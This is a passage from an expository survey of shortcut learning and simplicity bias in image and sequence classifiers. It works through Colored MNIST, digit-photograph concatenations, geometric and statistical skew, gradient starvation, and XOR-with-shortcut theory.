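Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) compared two models of very different capacity on coloured digits in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*. The low-capacity model was softmax regression, which has no hidden layers and computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the pixels. The high-capacity model was ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network. They trained each model separately on coloured digits and on regular grey ones, then tested each trained version on both. The scores are averages over ten runs.

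| Training digits | Test digits | Softmax regression | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured | Coloured | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Coloured | Regular | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| Regular | Regular | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Regular | Coloured | 89.9% | 96.9% |

After training on coloured digits, the larger network did better than the smaller one in distribution but much worse out of distribution. It had enough capacity to classify regular digits, since it got 99.6% of them right when trained on them. Accuracy on regular digits had a large standard deviation across runs, 8.2 points for the small network and 12.8 for the large one, but the 23-point difference between them over ten runs is too large to put down to chance.

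Dagaev and colleagues used Li and Vasconcelos's dataset, which has ten labels rather than the two in Arjovsky and colleagues' dataset, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. None of its labels are flipped, so shape completely determines the label and colour can at best predict it equally well. ResNet-56's failure is therefore the second kind that Puli and colleagues describe, in which a rule based on shape would have done just as well in training.

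The test also differs in that it removes the colours instead of reversing them. A network that used only colour could only guess and would score about 10%. ResNet-56 scored 38.4%, so it had learned something about shape. Some of its errors could have come from the grey digits being unfamiliar, since they may be unlike anything it saw in training, whereas reversed colours all appear in training. Li and Vasconcelos varied how much the colours overlapped and found that a small convolutional network's accuracy on grey digits fell as colour became more informative, almost to 10% at the extreme.

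The comparison between softmax regression and ResNet-56 doesn't show that larger networks generally rely more on shortcuts, because the two differ in depth and architecture as well as in size. Dagaev and colleagues also trained a small and a large model on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, after giving every class its own artistic texture. On ordinary photographs, the small model scored 0.7% and the large one 0.5%. Both scores are so close to the 0.5% expected from guessing that the experiment can't show which model relied more on texture.

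Dagaev and colleagues draw the more practical lesson that a very simple model's success on a hard task is a warning sign. ResNet-56 beat softmax regression by 8.8 points on regular digits but by only 2.9 on coloured digits, which suggests that the coloured task has an easy solution. The comparison needs no OOD data, but it can't show whether the easy solution is wrong, since some tasks really are easy.

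### How far an artificial dataset can support general claims

Colored MNIST is an extreme case by design. It flips a quarter of the labels at random, ties colour to the resulting labels, and then almost completely reverses that strong correlation in the test set. Few changes of hospital or camera would reverse a correlation so thoroughly, so the 17.1% score can't be used to estimate how often or how badly real networks fail.

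Colored MNIST does support the more limited claim that reaching the best possible ID accuracy can make OOD accuracy worse. This follows from the arithmetic and holds for any data in which the shortcut is the better predictor. Li and Vasconcelos call their own coloured digits "contrived", but argue that similar problems are common in practice. People usually collect the test set the same way as the training set, so both contain the same bias, and collecting more data that way doesn't remove it.

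Whether a real task resembles the original dataset depends on where its labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that when people label photographs by looking at them, the picture more or less determines the label. A photograph of a cow contains enough to recognise the cow, so the grass around it adds no necessary information, though it may be easier to use. They contrast this with predicting a tumour biopsy result from an X-ray, which may not contain enough to determine the result. In that case, a sign of which hospital took the X-ray can make the best possible prediction more accurate, as colour does for the digits.

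The original experiment cannot show that networks prefer easy features, because a learner with no such preference would have produced the same result. Cleaner tests make the intended feature fully reliable. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) used pictures with four shapes and four textures, where the label was the shape and the texture usually matched it. A small convolutional network scored 89.4% on matching pictures and 5.6% on conflicting ones. When the textures were random early in training, it scored 87.7% and 81.2%, so it could learn shape. A small vision transformer, a different kind of image network, scored 100% and 3.8% after normal training, so the preference is not limited to one architecture, though these pictures are artificial too.

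Researchers still use Arjovsky and colleagues' construction. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), for example, trains on the 90% environment alone. Others have made the planted cues more realistic. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and adds one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, like the markers in pictures of skin lesions; a background that correlates with the label; or a colour cast over the whole picture, like the difference between two clinics' cameras. Each shortcut comes in three strengths, and a further version adds the same cue at random to separate the effect of the correlation from that of the cue itself.

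## Digits joined to photographs: networks keep the simplest predictive feature

In the original Colored MNIST experiment, colour was both the easier feature and the better predictor, so the experiment couldn't show whether networks used colour because it was easy. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used images in which an easy feature and a hard one each determine the label. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. A network could classify these images by the digit, the vehicle or both.

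The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. Researchers call this simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. Many also think it is one reason networks do well in distribution.

### Randomising one half of the image

Shah and colleagues tested what a trained network relied on by replacing one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. The replacement matches the label about half the time. If a network uses only the digit, randomising the digits should cut its accuracy to 50%, while randomising the photographs should not affect its accuracy.

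After training on 50,000 joined images, four standard convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) classified ordinary test images almost perfectly. The table below gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a network's scores separate the two classes. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The last two rows come from artificial data made of "lines" and "slabs".

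| Simple feature | Complex features | Simple feature randomised | Complex features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |
| Line | 49 five-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab | 49 seven-slabs | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Randomising the photographs hardly changed the distribution of the networks' scores. The networks were about as confident about a 0 joined to a truck as about a 0 joined to a car, so their confidence would not have revealed that the digit and photograph conflicted.

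In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the experiment with a four-layer fully connected network and a harsher test. He exchanged the 0s and 1s, so that every digit matched the wrong label, and the error rate rose to nearly 100%. Exchanging the cars and trucks did not change the error rate.

The joined images don't fully isolate the effect of simplicity, because the digit was in practice a slightly better predictor than the photograph as well as an easier one. GoogLeNet scored 95.4% when Shah and colleagues trained it on the photographs alone. Their artificial data remove this difference in predictive accuracy.

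### Lines and slabs

Each artificial example is a list of 50 numbers, and each number is a feature. In a linear feature, the negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and the positive ones between 0.1 and 1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a slab feature, the two classes alternate along the line. With three slabs, for instance, the negative examples lie in the middle and the positive ones on both sides, so a rule needs two cuts. Five slabs need four cuts, and seven slabs need six. (Before training, Shah and colleagues also rotated the data, which mixes the 50 features across the inputs.)

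A feature's complexity is defined as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that uses only that feature and classifies as accurately as the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, a five-slab feature needs four, and a seven-slab feature needs six.

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the simplest feature alone. The same networks reached 100% accuracy on the slabs when the simple feature was absent, so they had enough capacity and data to learn the other features. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the line when given one line and 249 five-slabs. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer.

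A network that uses only the line fails when the line changes, whereas a rule that averaged all 50 features would survive a change to any one of them. Shah and colleagues looked for a single small alteration that would cause the most errors when added to every input. In the data with one line and many five-slabs, 99.6% of the alteration fell on the line, and for DenseNet-121 on the joined images, 99.3% fell on the digit.

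### When the simple feature predicts less well

In these experiments the simple feature was as reliable as the complex ones, so ignoring the complex ones did not lower in-distribution accuracy. Shah and colleagues then made the line less reliable. They placed 10% of the examples between −0.1 and 0.1, where the position gives no information about the label, so the best rule based on the line is right 95% of the time. The other 49 features were seven-slabs, and any one of them could have given 100% accuracy.

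Six fully connected networks of different sizes, each tuned over 180 combinations of training settings, scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on an in-distribution test. Randomising all the slabs left their accuracy at about 94%, and randomising the line cut it to about 50%.

Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the line alone can reach. The networks must therefore have memorised most of the ambiguous training examples, although a slab would have classified them correctly and worked on new data too. Simplicity bias can lower ID accuracy as well as OOD accuracy. An ordinary test would show the lower score, but anyone who didn't know that 100% was possible would think 95% was a good result.

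### Ensembles, adversarial training and blocked directions

An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, which helps if they make different mistakes. When all the features were five-slabs, and so equally simple, different networks relied on different ones. With a small training set, single networks scored about 75%, and combining ten of them added about 20 points. Shah and colleagues then tested ensembles on data that combined slabs with a very noisy line, which alone allowed 75% accuracy. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every network used the line and misclassified the same examples.

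Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail, did not remove the bias either. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues used data with ten five-slabs, which had narrow gaps between the classes, and ten seven-slabs, which had wider gaps. A rule using only the five-slabs can withstand alterations up to a size of 0.30, while one using all twenty features can withstand about 0.62. The trained networks combined several five-slabs to withstand alterations up to 0.25 and did not use the seven-slabs. When the training alterations were 0.30 or larger, accuracy fell to 50%.

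Training worked somewhat better when it started from a network that already used the slabs. After further training on data that included a line, the network still relied partly on the slabs but also began to use the line.

Yunis tried to force networks to learn the vehicles. After each round of training, he recorded the three strongest directions in every weight matrix, then trained a new network that could not use them. The next networks relied on finer details of the digits instead. In later rounds, with more directions blocked, swapping the cars and trucks produced error rates above 70%, so the networks had learned to use the photographs. But errors on ordinary validation images had also risen. On larger image classifiers, the method did no better than ordinary ensembles.

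### What "simple" means

The piece count works for slabs because Shah and colleagues designed them around it, but it is hard to count the pieces needed to separate photographs of cars from photographs of trucks. A NeurIPS reviewer of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) raises this objection and adds that the claim that MNIST is simpler than CIFAR-10 is intuitive but not otherwise justified. The reviewer also points out, correctly, that for any learner with a preference for simplicity, someone can construct data on which it fails. The experiments show how strong the preference can be, but not how often real data resemble the constructed data.

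In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the upper layers of an untrained network with random weights. Their pictures showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In an untrained AlexNet, colour was the easiest to read, with perfect accuracy at the last convolutional layer, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of the features predicted the label equally well. After training, colour was much easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture, the same order as before. Sometimes the less readable of the two features was harder to read than it had been in the untrained network.

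This measures what a network represents, which may differ from what it uses to decide. Hermann and Lampinen tested what networks use by training them on lists of 32 binary numbers. Half of each list carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature that requires an exclusive-or (XOR) computation, where no single number is informative. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. The hard feature may have been especially difficult to learn from just 256 training examples, but networks did use it when the easy feature was a poor predictor.

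Hermann and colleagues later measured this trade-off in their work on predictivity and availability. The two features in their data were correlated, so even the best possible classifier relied on the shortcut to some extent. They therefore calculated how much more a network relied on it than that classifier did, on a scale from −1 to 1, and called the difference shortcut bias. One example network scored 0.53. They found a clear bias when the shortcut's values were 64 times as large as the intended feature's, even though the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the intended feature 90%.

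The bias depended on the network as well as the data. Linear models showed almost no bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it, and extra layers increased it. A similar bias appeared in networks trained on photographs of celebrities to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive". They relied more on whether the person was smiling than the training statistics justified.

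Hermann and colleagues increased availability in pictures by making an object larger, but even a single pixel can be easy to learn when it is identical across a whole class. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using the same colour and position for all the images of a class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 15.56% on unaltered test images, against 94.01% after normal training.

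Other researchers define simple features as those that vary slowly across the input, those that a small model can learn, or those with a short description. Paren (2026) reviews these definitions in *Sometimes less is more* and finds no consensus, but expects them to agree in most practical cases because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function. The piece count requires knowing how the data were made, whereas anyone with labels for the candidate features can examine a network before training it.

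### When the simplest rule is the intended one

As in Wilson's account of generalisation, a rule based on what the photographs contain is simpler than a list of memorised answers, so simplicity bias favours the rule that works on new photographs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites several studies that link simplicity bias to good generalisation.

A shortcut is also simpler than memorising and works on new photographs from the same distribution. The argument therefore explains good ID accuracy but gives no reason to expect the network to learn the intended rule. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that the preference for small changes to the starting weights helps generalisation only if the training and test data share a distribution. Their altered pixel gave the network a solution closer to its starting weights than the one that recognises objects.

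Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when a network should choose which rule. They treat learning as data compression. A rule costs $L$ bits to describe, and each label then costs a further $c$ bits on average, depending on how well the rule predicts it. For $N$ training examples the total is

$$L + N c$$

A complex rule with a lower cost per label becomes cheaper overall once $N$ exceeds

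$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{c_{\text{simple}} - c_{\text{complex}}}$$

For example, a colour rule that is right 85% of the time leaves 0.61 bits per label to encode, and a shape rule that is right 95% of the time leaves 0.29. If the shape rule itself takes 2,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description only above about 6,200 examples. With fewer examples, simplicity bias favours the colour shortcut, and collecting more data of the same kind helps.

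More training data can also make out-of-distribution performance worse. Marty and colleagues tested their account on a version of Colored MNIST in which every image also carried a small watermark in the last column of pixels. Each environment had its own set of watermarks, which together with the other features allowed better predictions than the digit's shape alone. Using the watermarks meant learning many arbitrary patterns, so the intended rule, based on shape, was simpler. At moderate amounts of data, simplicity bias led the networks to rely on shape. With more data they switched to the watermarks, which would fail in a new environment.

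Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. They estimated each rule's description length from how quickly the same kind of network learned the corresponding feature when it was the only informative one, which makes the agreement less surprising. Still, these estimates predicted what networks did when several features competed.

A strong simplicity bias can also help with noisy data and hurt with complex features. Paren trained transformers and fully connected networks on parity features, where the label depends on whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions is odd or even. The feature is harder to learn when it involves more positions. The transformers coped better with wrong labels but struggled to learn parities over many positions, even with plenty of data. The fully connected networks overfitted more but kept improving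 with more data. Paren attributes the difference to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used more regularisation, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

For the digits joined to photographs, the formula gives no switching point. The digit predicts every label, so $c_{\text{simple}}$ is zero, and no number of such images would make learning about the vehicles worthwhile. The networks' rule is the intended one if the task is reading digits, but it is useless for telling cars from trucks.

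## Linear and XOR models: why training favours the shortcut

The networks that ignored the vehicles had a much simpler feature available, the digit. Training can also favour a shortcut when both features are equally simple, as a linear model with two inputs shows.

Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1, the intended feature equals $y$, and the shortcut feature equals $10y$. The model multiplies the two features by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. It fits every training example exactly if

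$$w_1 + 10w_2 = 1$$

The weights (1, 0) satisfy this with the intended feature alone. Gradient descent from zero weights instead reaches the solution with the smallest norm, which is

$$(w_1, w_2) = \frac{(1,\, 10)}{101}$$

The intended feature now supplies 1/101 of the output, and the shortcut supplies 100/101, or 99%. If a new environment reverses the shortcut, the output becomes $(1-100)y/101$, or $-0.98y$. The model has zero training error but gets the sign wrong on every OOD example. Its weights have a norm of about 0.1, compared with 1 for the weights (1, 0), because a feature with large values needs only a small weight.

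If the training data contained a single conflicting example, an exact fit would also require $w_1 - 10w_2 = 1$. The only solution to both equations is (1, 0), which puts no weight on the shortcut. Real training sets usually contain a few conflicting examples, such as cows on sand, and the two-input model can't explain why networks trained on them still rely on the shortcut.

### An easy task

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the cause in tasks that a linear model ought to find easy. Their tasks meet five conditions:

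1. The intended feature determines the label in every environment.
2. The intended feature has the same distribution in every environment.
3. Among examples with the same label, the shortcut is independent of the intended feature.
4. The shortcut takes only two values in training, $+B$ and $-B$.
5. The input lists the two features separately instead of mixing them.

Each condition excludes a different cause of failure. The first excludes the original Colored MNIST, where flipped labels made colour the better predictor. The second excludes test examples that are simply harder, such as half-hidden cows. To show why the fifth matters, Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 photograph, regardless of class, and brightened it in the test images. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27 points, because that channel also carried a faint copy of the photograph.

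Their theory concerns the maximum-margin classifier, the linear rule with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. If a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss eventually approaches this classifier, up to scale.

In the simplest easy task, the intended feature equals $y$ and the shortcut equals $By$ or $-By$. With two labels, that makes four possible points, like cows and camels on grass and sand. The classifier must satisfy

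$$w_1 + Bw_2 \ge 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_1 - Bw_2 \ge 1$$

Adding the two conditions gives $w_1 \ge 1$, so the smallest weights are (1, 0) and the classifier ignores the shortcut. This holds for any $B$ and however rare the conflicting examples are, as long as there are some. The four points therefore don't reproduce the failure, even though they seem to capture the cow and camel problem.

### Geometric skew

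The four-point example leaves out differences in difficulty between examples. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the smallest norm that fits a set of MNIST digits by their intended features alone, and found that it grows with the number of digits. They suspect this is because larger sets include more of the rare, hard examples. A small group of conflicting examples therefore takes much less norm to fit than the whole training set.

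Take 1,000 training examples with $B = 1$. One in 100 is hard, with an intended feature of $0.1y$ instead of $y$, and one in 100, chosen independently, is a conflicting example. There will be about ten hard examples, nearly all of them with an agreeing shortcut, and a 90% chance that none of the ten conflicting examples is hard. Fitting everything by the intended feature alone requires $w_1 = 10$, because of the hard examples. With the shortcut, the conditions that matter are

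$$0.1w_1 + w_2 \ge 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_1 - w_2 \ge 1$$

The first constraint comes from the hard examples and the second from the conflicting ones. The smallest weights that satisfy both are about (1.82, 0.82), with a norm of 2.0 instead of 10. This model classifies every training example correctly, including the conflicting ones. But it misclassifies a new example that is both hard and conflicting, because the score is 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64. Only one in 10,000 in-distribution examples is of this kind. If a new environment reverses the shortcut in every example, the model gets all the hard ones wrong.

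The general argument compares the norms of two weight vectors that use only the intended features. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest-norm vector that fits all the training examples, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest-norm vector that fits the conflicting examples while keeping the rest on the correct side. With $B = 1$, a shortcut weight of 1 is enough to fit the agreeing examples. It gives the conflicting examples a score of −1, so the intended features must add 2 to bring them to a score of 1. Doubling $w_{\text{min}}$ does this, and the total norm is then $\sqrt{1 + 4\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert^2}$. The smallest-norm classifier that fits all the examples can't have a larger norm than this.

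If that classifier has a shortcut weight $s$ below 1, its intended features must still supply at least $1-s$ on the agreeing examples, which takes a norm of at least $(1-s)\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$. Therefore

$$s \ge 1 - \frac{\sqrt{1 + 4\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert^2}}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}$$

In the example the two norms are 1 and 10, so the shortcut weight must be at least 0.78, and its actual value is 0.82. The conflicting examples need $1+s$ from the intended features, so $s$ also has an upper limit of $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert / \lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert - 1$. If the conflicting examples are as hard to fit as the whole set, this limit is zero and the classifier gives the shortcut no weight. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew.

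They tested this explanation on MNIST with a linear classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Its inputs were 50,000 fixed random features of each image and one added shortcut. As the shortcut's agreement with the label in training rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy fell progressively on a test with the shortcut reversed. The same happened with two classes of CIFAR-10.

For neural networks, which have no single agreed measure of margin, the researchers measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. On MNIST, this distance grew with the number of training examples. On CIFAR-10, it levelled off when the step size shrank during training but grew when the step size stayed fixed. The researchers also drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images, and the line pattern matched the class in half of the training images. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 10 points when the link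 between pattern and class changed.

A test on medical data shows the size of the effect more clearly. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate people with lower and higher levels of obesity. In the training sample, whether a person took public transport matched the label for 581 people and conflicted with it for 10. The classifier scored 99.5% on new people when the two matched and 57.2% when they conflicted. A classifier trained on the original data, where transport and label were almost unrelated, made no test errors.

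The shortcut may be something a person would not notice. In another experiment, the researchers tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green regardless of the animal, with only about one green photograph in 1,000. A ResNet then lost at least 20 points on a test where every photograph was green. Although the colour was not correlated with the label, the difference between the blue and green channels was. In a blue photograph, this difference is a copy of the picture at about 90% of its original strength, and in a green one it is a negative. A rule that uses the difference therefore works on nearly all the training photographs but goes wrong on green ones.

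### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can also rely on the shortcut in the four-point task, where the maximum-margin classifier ignores it. The reason is that training stops long before it reaches that classifier. Nagarajan and colleagues solved this case exactly for the exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy. If a share $p$ of the examples has an agreeing shortcut and $B = 1$, the loss is

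$$p\,e^{-(w_1 + w_2)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_1 - w_2)}$$

Starting from zero weights and taking very small steps, after a training time $t$ (the number of steps times the step size) the scores of the agreeing and conflicting examples are

$$w_1 + w_2 = \ln(1 + 2pt) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_1 - w_2 = \ln\big(1 + 2(1-p)t\big)$$

Half the difference between them is the shortcut weight. For $p = 0.9$ the weights develop like this:

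| Training time $t$ | Intended weight | Shortcut weight | Ratio of shortcut to intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The first training steps follow the average example, in which the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, so they raise both weights. The shortcut weight then approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.10, and never decreases. Its relative importance falls because the intended weight keeps growing, but that growth is only logarithmic in training time. The shortcut weight would take a training time of about $10^{48}$ to fall to 1% of the intended weight. Nagarajan and colleagues use the term statistical skew for this effect of having more examples where the shortcut agrees with the label than where it disagrees. They prove a similar result for easy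 tasks with many intended features, as long as there is no geometric skew.

In the four-point task, the leftover weight does little harm because the intended weight is larger, so the model still classifies all four points correctly. At $t = 10{,}000$, a conflicting shortcut would have to be about eight times as large as in training to change the answer. If the intended features were weaker, a smaller shortcut would be enough.

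To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built datasets with neither skew by pairing each image with every value of the shortcut. They then repeated the images whose shortcut agreed with the label until these outnumbered the conflicting ones about ten to one. Repeating an example doesn't alter the maximum-margin classifier, so any extra reliance on the shortcut had to come from the unequal numbers. A fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both became less robust. The ResNet was not completely robust even on the balanced data, and the researchers suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

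Repeating the conflicting examples until they are as numerous as the others removes the statistical skew but not the geometric skew. Ten pictures of cows on sand are no more varied after each has been repeated 100 times.

### Gradient starvation

Both skews appear in linear models with a fixed set of features. In a network that learns its features, a shortcut can also keep the network from learning other features. With the cross-entropy loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. This probability is 50% when the model gives both labels equal probability. Once a shortcut has raised the log-odds of the correct label to 5, it is 0.7%, and the example's influence has shrunk about 75-fold. The influence shrinks for every feature in the example, including those that the model has not yet learned.

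*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. A linear model trained with squared error learns independent directions in the data separately, but cross-entropy links them because an example's influence on training depends on its total score. The 2020 paper proves that starvation occurs with two classes and two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength, in very wide networks whose output is almost a linear function of their parameters.

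A small experiment from the same paper shows the effect. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes and learned a curved boundary. When a small shift left a narrow gap between them, it used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser didn't change this.

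The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the square of the network's outputs. This discourages very confident answers, so the shortcut can't push the scores so high that the examples lose their influence on training. On Colored MNIST, with the training environments pooled, the penalty raised accuracy in the reversed environment from 23.7% to 68.4%. The penalised network still learned colour. On blank pictures with reversed colours, it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4%, but only the ordinary one answered with complete confidence. Shape could therefore override colour in the penalised network when a digit was present.

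The researchers used the test environment to choose the penalty strength. This matters because one can't tell from the pooled training data whether colour or shape is the intended feature, or therefore how far to weaken colour. *Gradient Starvation* also suggests that starvation protects a network from overfitting when training and test data share the same dominant feature.

### An XOR rule with a linear shortcut

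LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network without treating it as almost linear. Each input has $d$ coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the XOR rule:

$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

Neither of the first two coordinates carries any information about the label by itself. The third coordinate, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The rest are random noise.

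The network has one hidden layer, and four hidden units would be enough to compute XOR exactly. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Every batch is new, so the network can't simply memorise a fixed training set. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's shortcut weight takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that the unit pushes towards the shortcut's answer.
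2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but they start far behind, by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The shortcut correlates with the label by itself, so the first steps already strengthen it, while XOR depends on a combination of coordinates that each unit initially responds to only weakly.
3. For the rest of training, the network is confident on the agreeing examples. Growth of the shortcut slows down, and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

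The theorem applies to training for roughly as many steps as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. After that many steps, with high probability, accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on agreeing examples and at most $d^{-C}$ on conflicting examples, where $C$ is a large constant. These accuracies approach 100% and 0% as $d$ grows, so the network has learned the shortcut even though it had enough data to learn XOR.

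The proof assumes that conflicting examples become vanishingly rare, with $\lambda$ shrinking faster than $1/\ln d$. The assumption matters only in the last phase. The shortcut stops growing once the network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of $1-\lambda$. With 10% conflicting examples that is 90%, so each agreeing example still has an influence of 0.1 and each conflicting one an influence of 0.9. Weighted by their numbers, the two groups cancel out on the shortcut, since they pull it in opposite directions. On XOR they add up, because XOR gives the right answer for both:

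$$(1-\lambda)\,\lambda + \lambda\,(1-\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

The total is 0.18 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.02 when 1% do, and it goes to zero as the conflicting examples disappear. A constant share of conflicting examples therefore steadily pushes the network towards the intended rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this only for a simplified model of a single unit, but their simulations are consistent with it. With enough conflicting examples, several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network later classified both groups correctly.

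The other units kept the shortcut, so the network split into two groups of units. Such a split would help explain why retraining only the last layer can work, since that layer can then favour the XOR units. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* assumes a similar split from early in training. Its theory predicts that training steps computed from the full dataset strengthen mainly the shortcut units, while small random batches strengthen mainly the intended ones. In its experiments on a two-class Colored MNIST, smaller batches reduced reliance on the shortcut, and adding noise to the images increased it.

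### When a stronger shortcut helps

The skews and the XOR theorem suggest that a shortcut does more harm the more often it agrees with the label. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found the opposite in small transformers. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. Chou and Hoang varied how often the shortcut agreed with the label in 16,384 training examples and tested on 2,048 examples in which the two always conflicted. The table shows the share of 30 runs that reached 100% accuracy on this test at some point in training.

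| Transformer | 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A strong shortcut harmed the one-layer models, as expected. The two-layer models also learned the shortcut first, scoring close to zero on the conflicting examples, but many later switched to the full sum, some only temporarily. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 largest models reached 100% at 90% agreement, but 15 of those 21 then fell back almost to the shortcut.

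Chou and Hoang explain the switch by shortcut saturation. Once the shortcut fits the agreeing examples, their gradients become small, and the misclassified conflicting examples dominate. At 90% agreement, the gradient from a conflicting example was on average 16.8 times as large as that from an agreeing one in the largest model, and 8.8 times as large in the smallest, which never stopped relying on the shortcut. A model that relies only on the shortcut should have a ratio of about 9, the same 0.9 to 0.1 as in the XOR network. At a ratio of 9, the total gradients from the two groups balance, because there are nine times as many agreeing examples. A high ratio is therefore not enough to make a model abandon the shortcut, and the larger ratio in the bigger models may be a result of the switch as much as its cause. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

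The benefit of depth is also less general than it appears from the table. On the task of finding a sum's remainder after division by three, with the largest number's remainder as the shortcut, the best one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer model in 27%. The effect of imbalance was more general. With the first number's remainder as the shortcut, the largest model succeeded in no runs when the shortcut agreed with the correct answer at the chance rate of about a third, but in 90% of runs at 50% agreement and 93% at 15%.

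The two papers are consistent with each other. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem applies only when conflicting examples become vanishingly rare, and only for a limited number of steps. In Chou and Hoang's odd-or-even task, at least 10% of the examples conflicted, and training ran for 15,000 passes through the data. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a constant share of conflicting examples, the network also learns the shortcut first and the intended rule later.

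The results do differ for balanced data, where the shortcut is uninformative. The XOR network learns its rule readily, while most of the two-layer transformers failed. They couldn't have been relying on the shortcut, which was right only half the time, so the sum itself must have been hard to learn. Imbalance may have helped because the shortcut was part of the solution. A network that can tell whether one number is odd has learned part of what it needs to tell whether a sum is odd. Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this explanation. Their score for how well an attention head encoded odd and even had already reached 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.87, when the shortcut was at its strongest. The explanation would also account for why 15% agreement helped, since training still rewards a network for working out the remainder when the shortcut is usually wrong.

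If that is the reason, the benefit shouldn't carry over to shortcuts that have nothing in common with the intended rule, such as the third coordinate in the XOR data or the grass behind a cow.

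## Waterbirds: network size, rare groups and retraining the last layer

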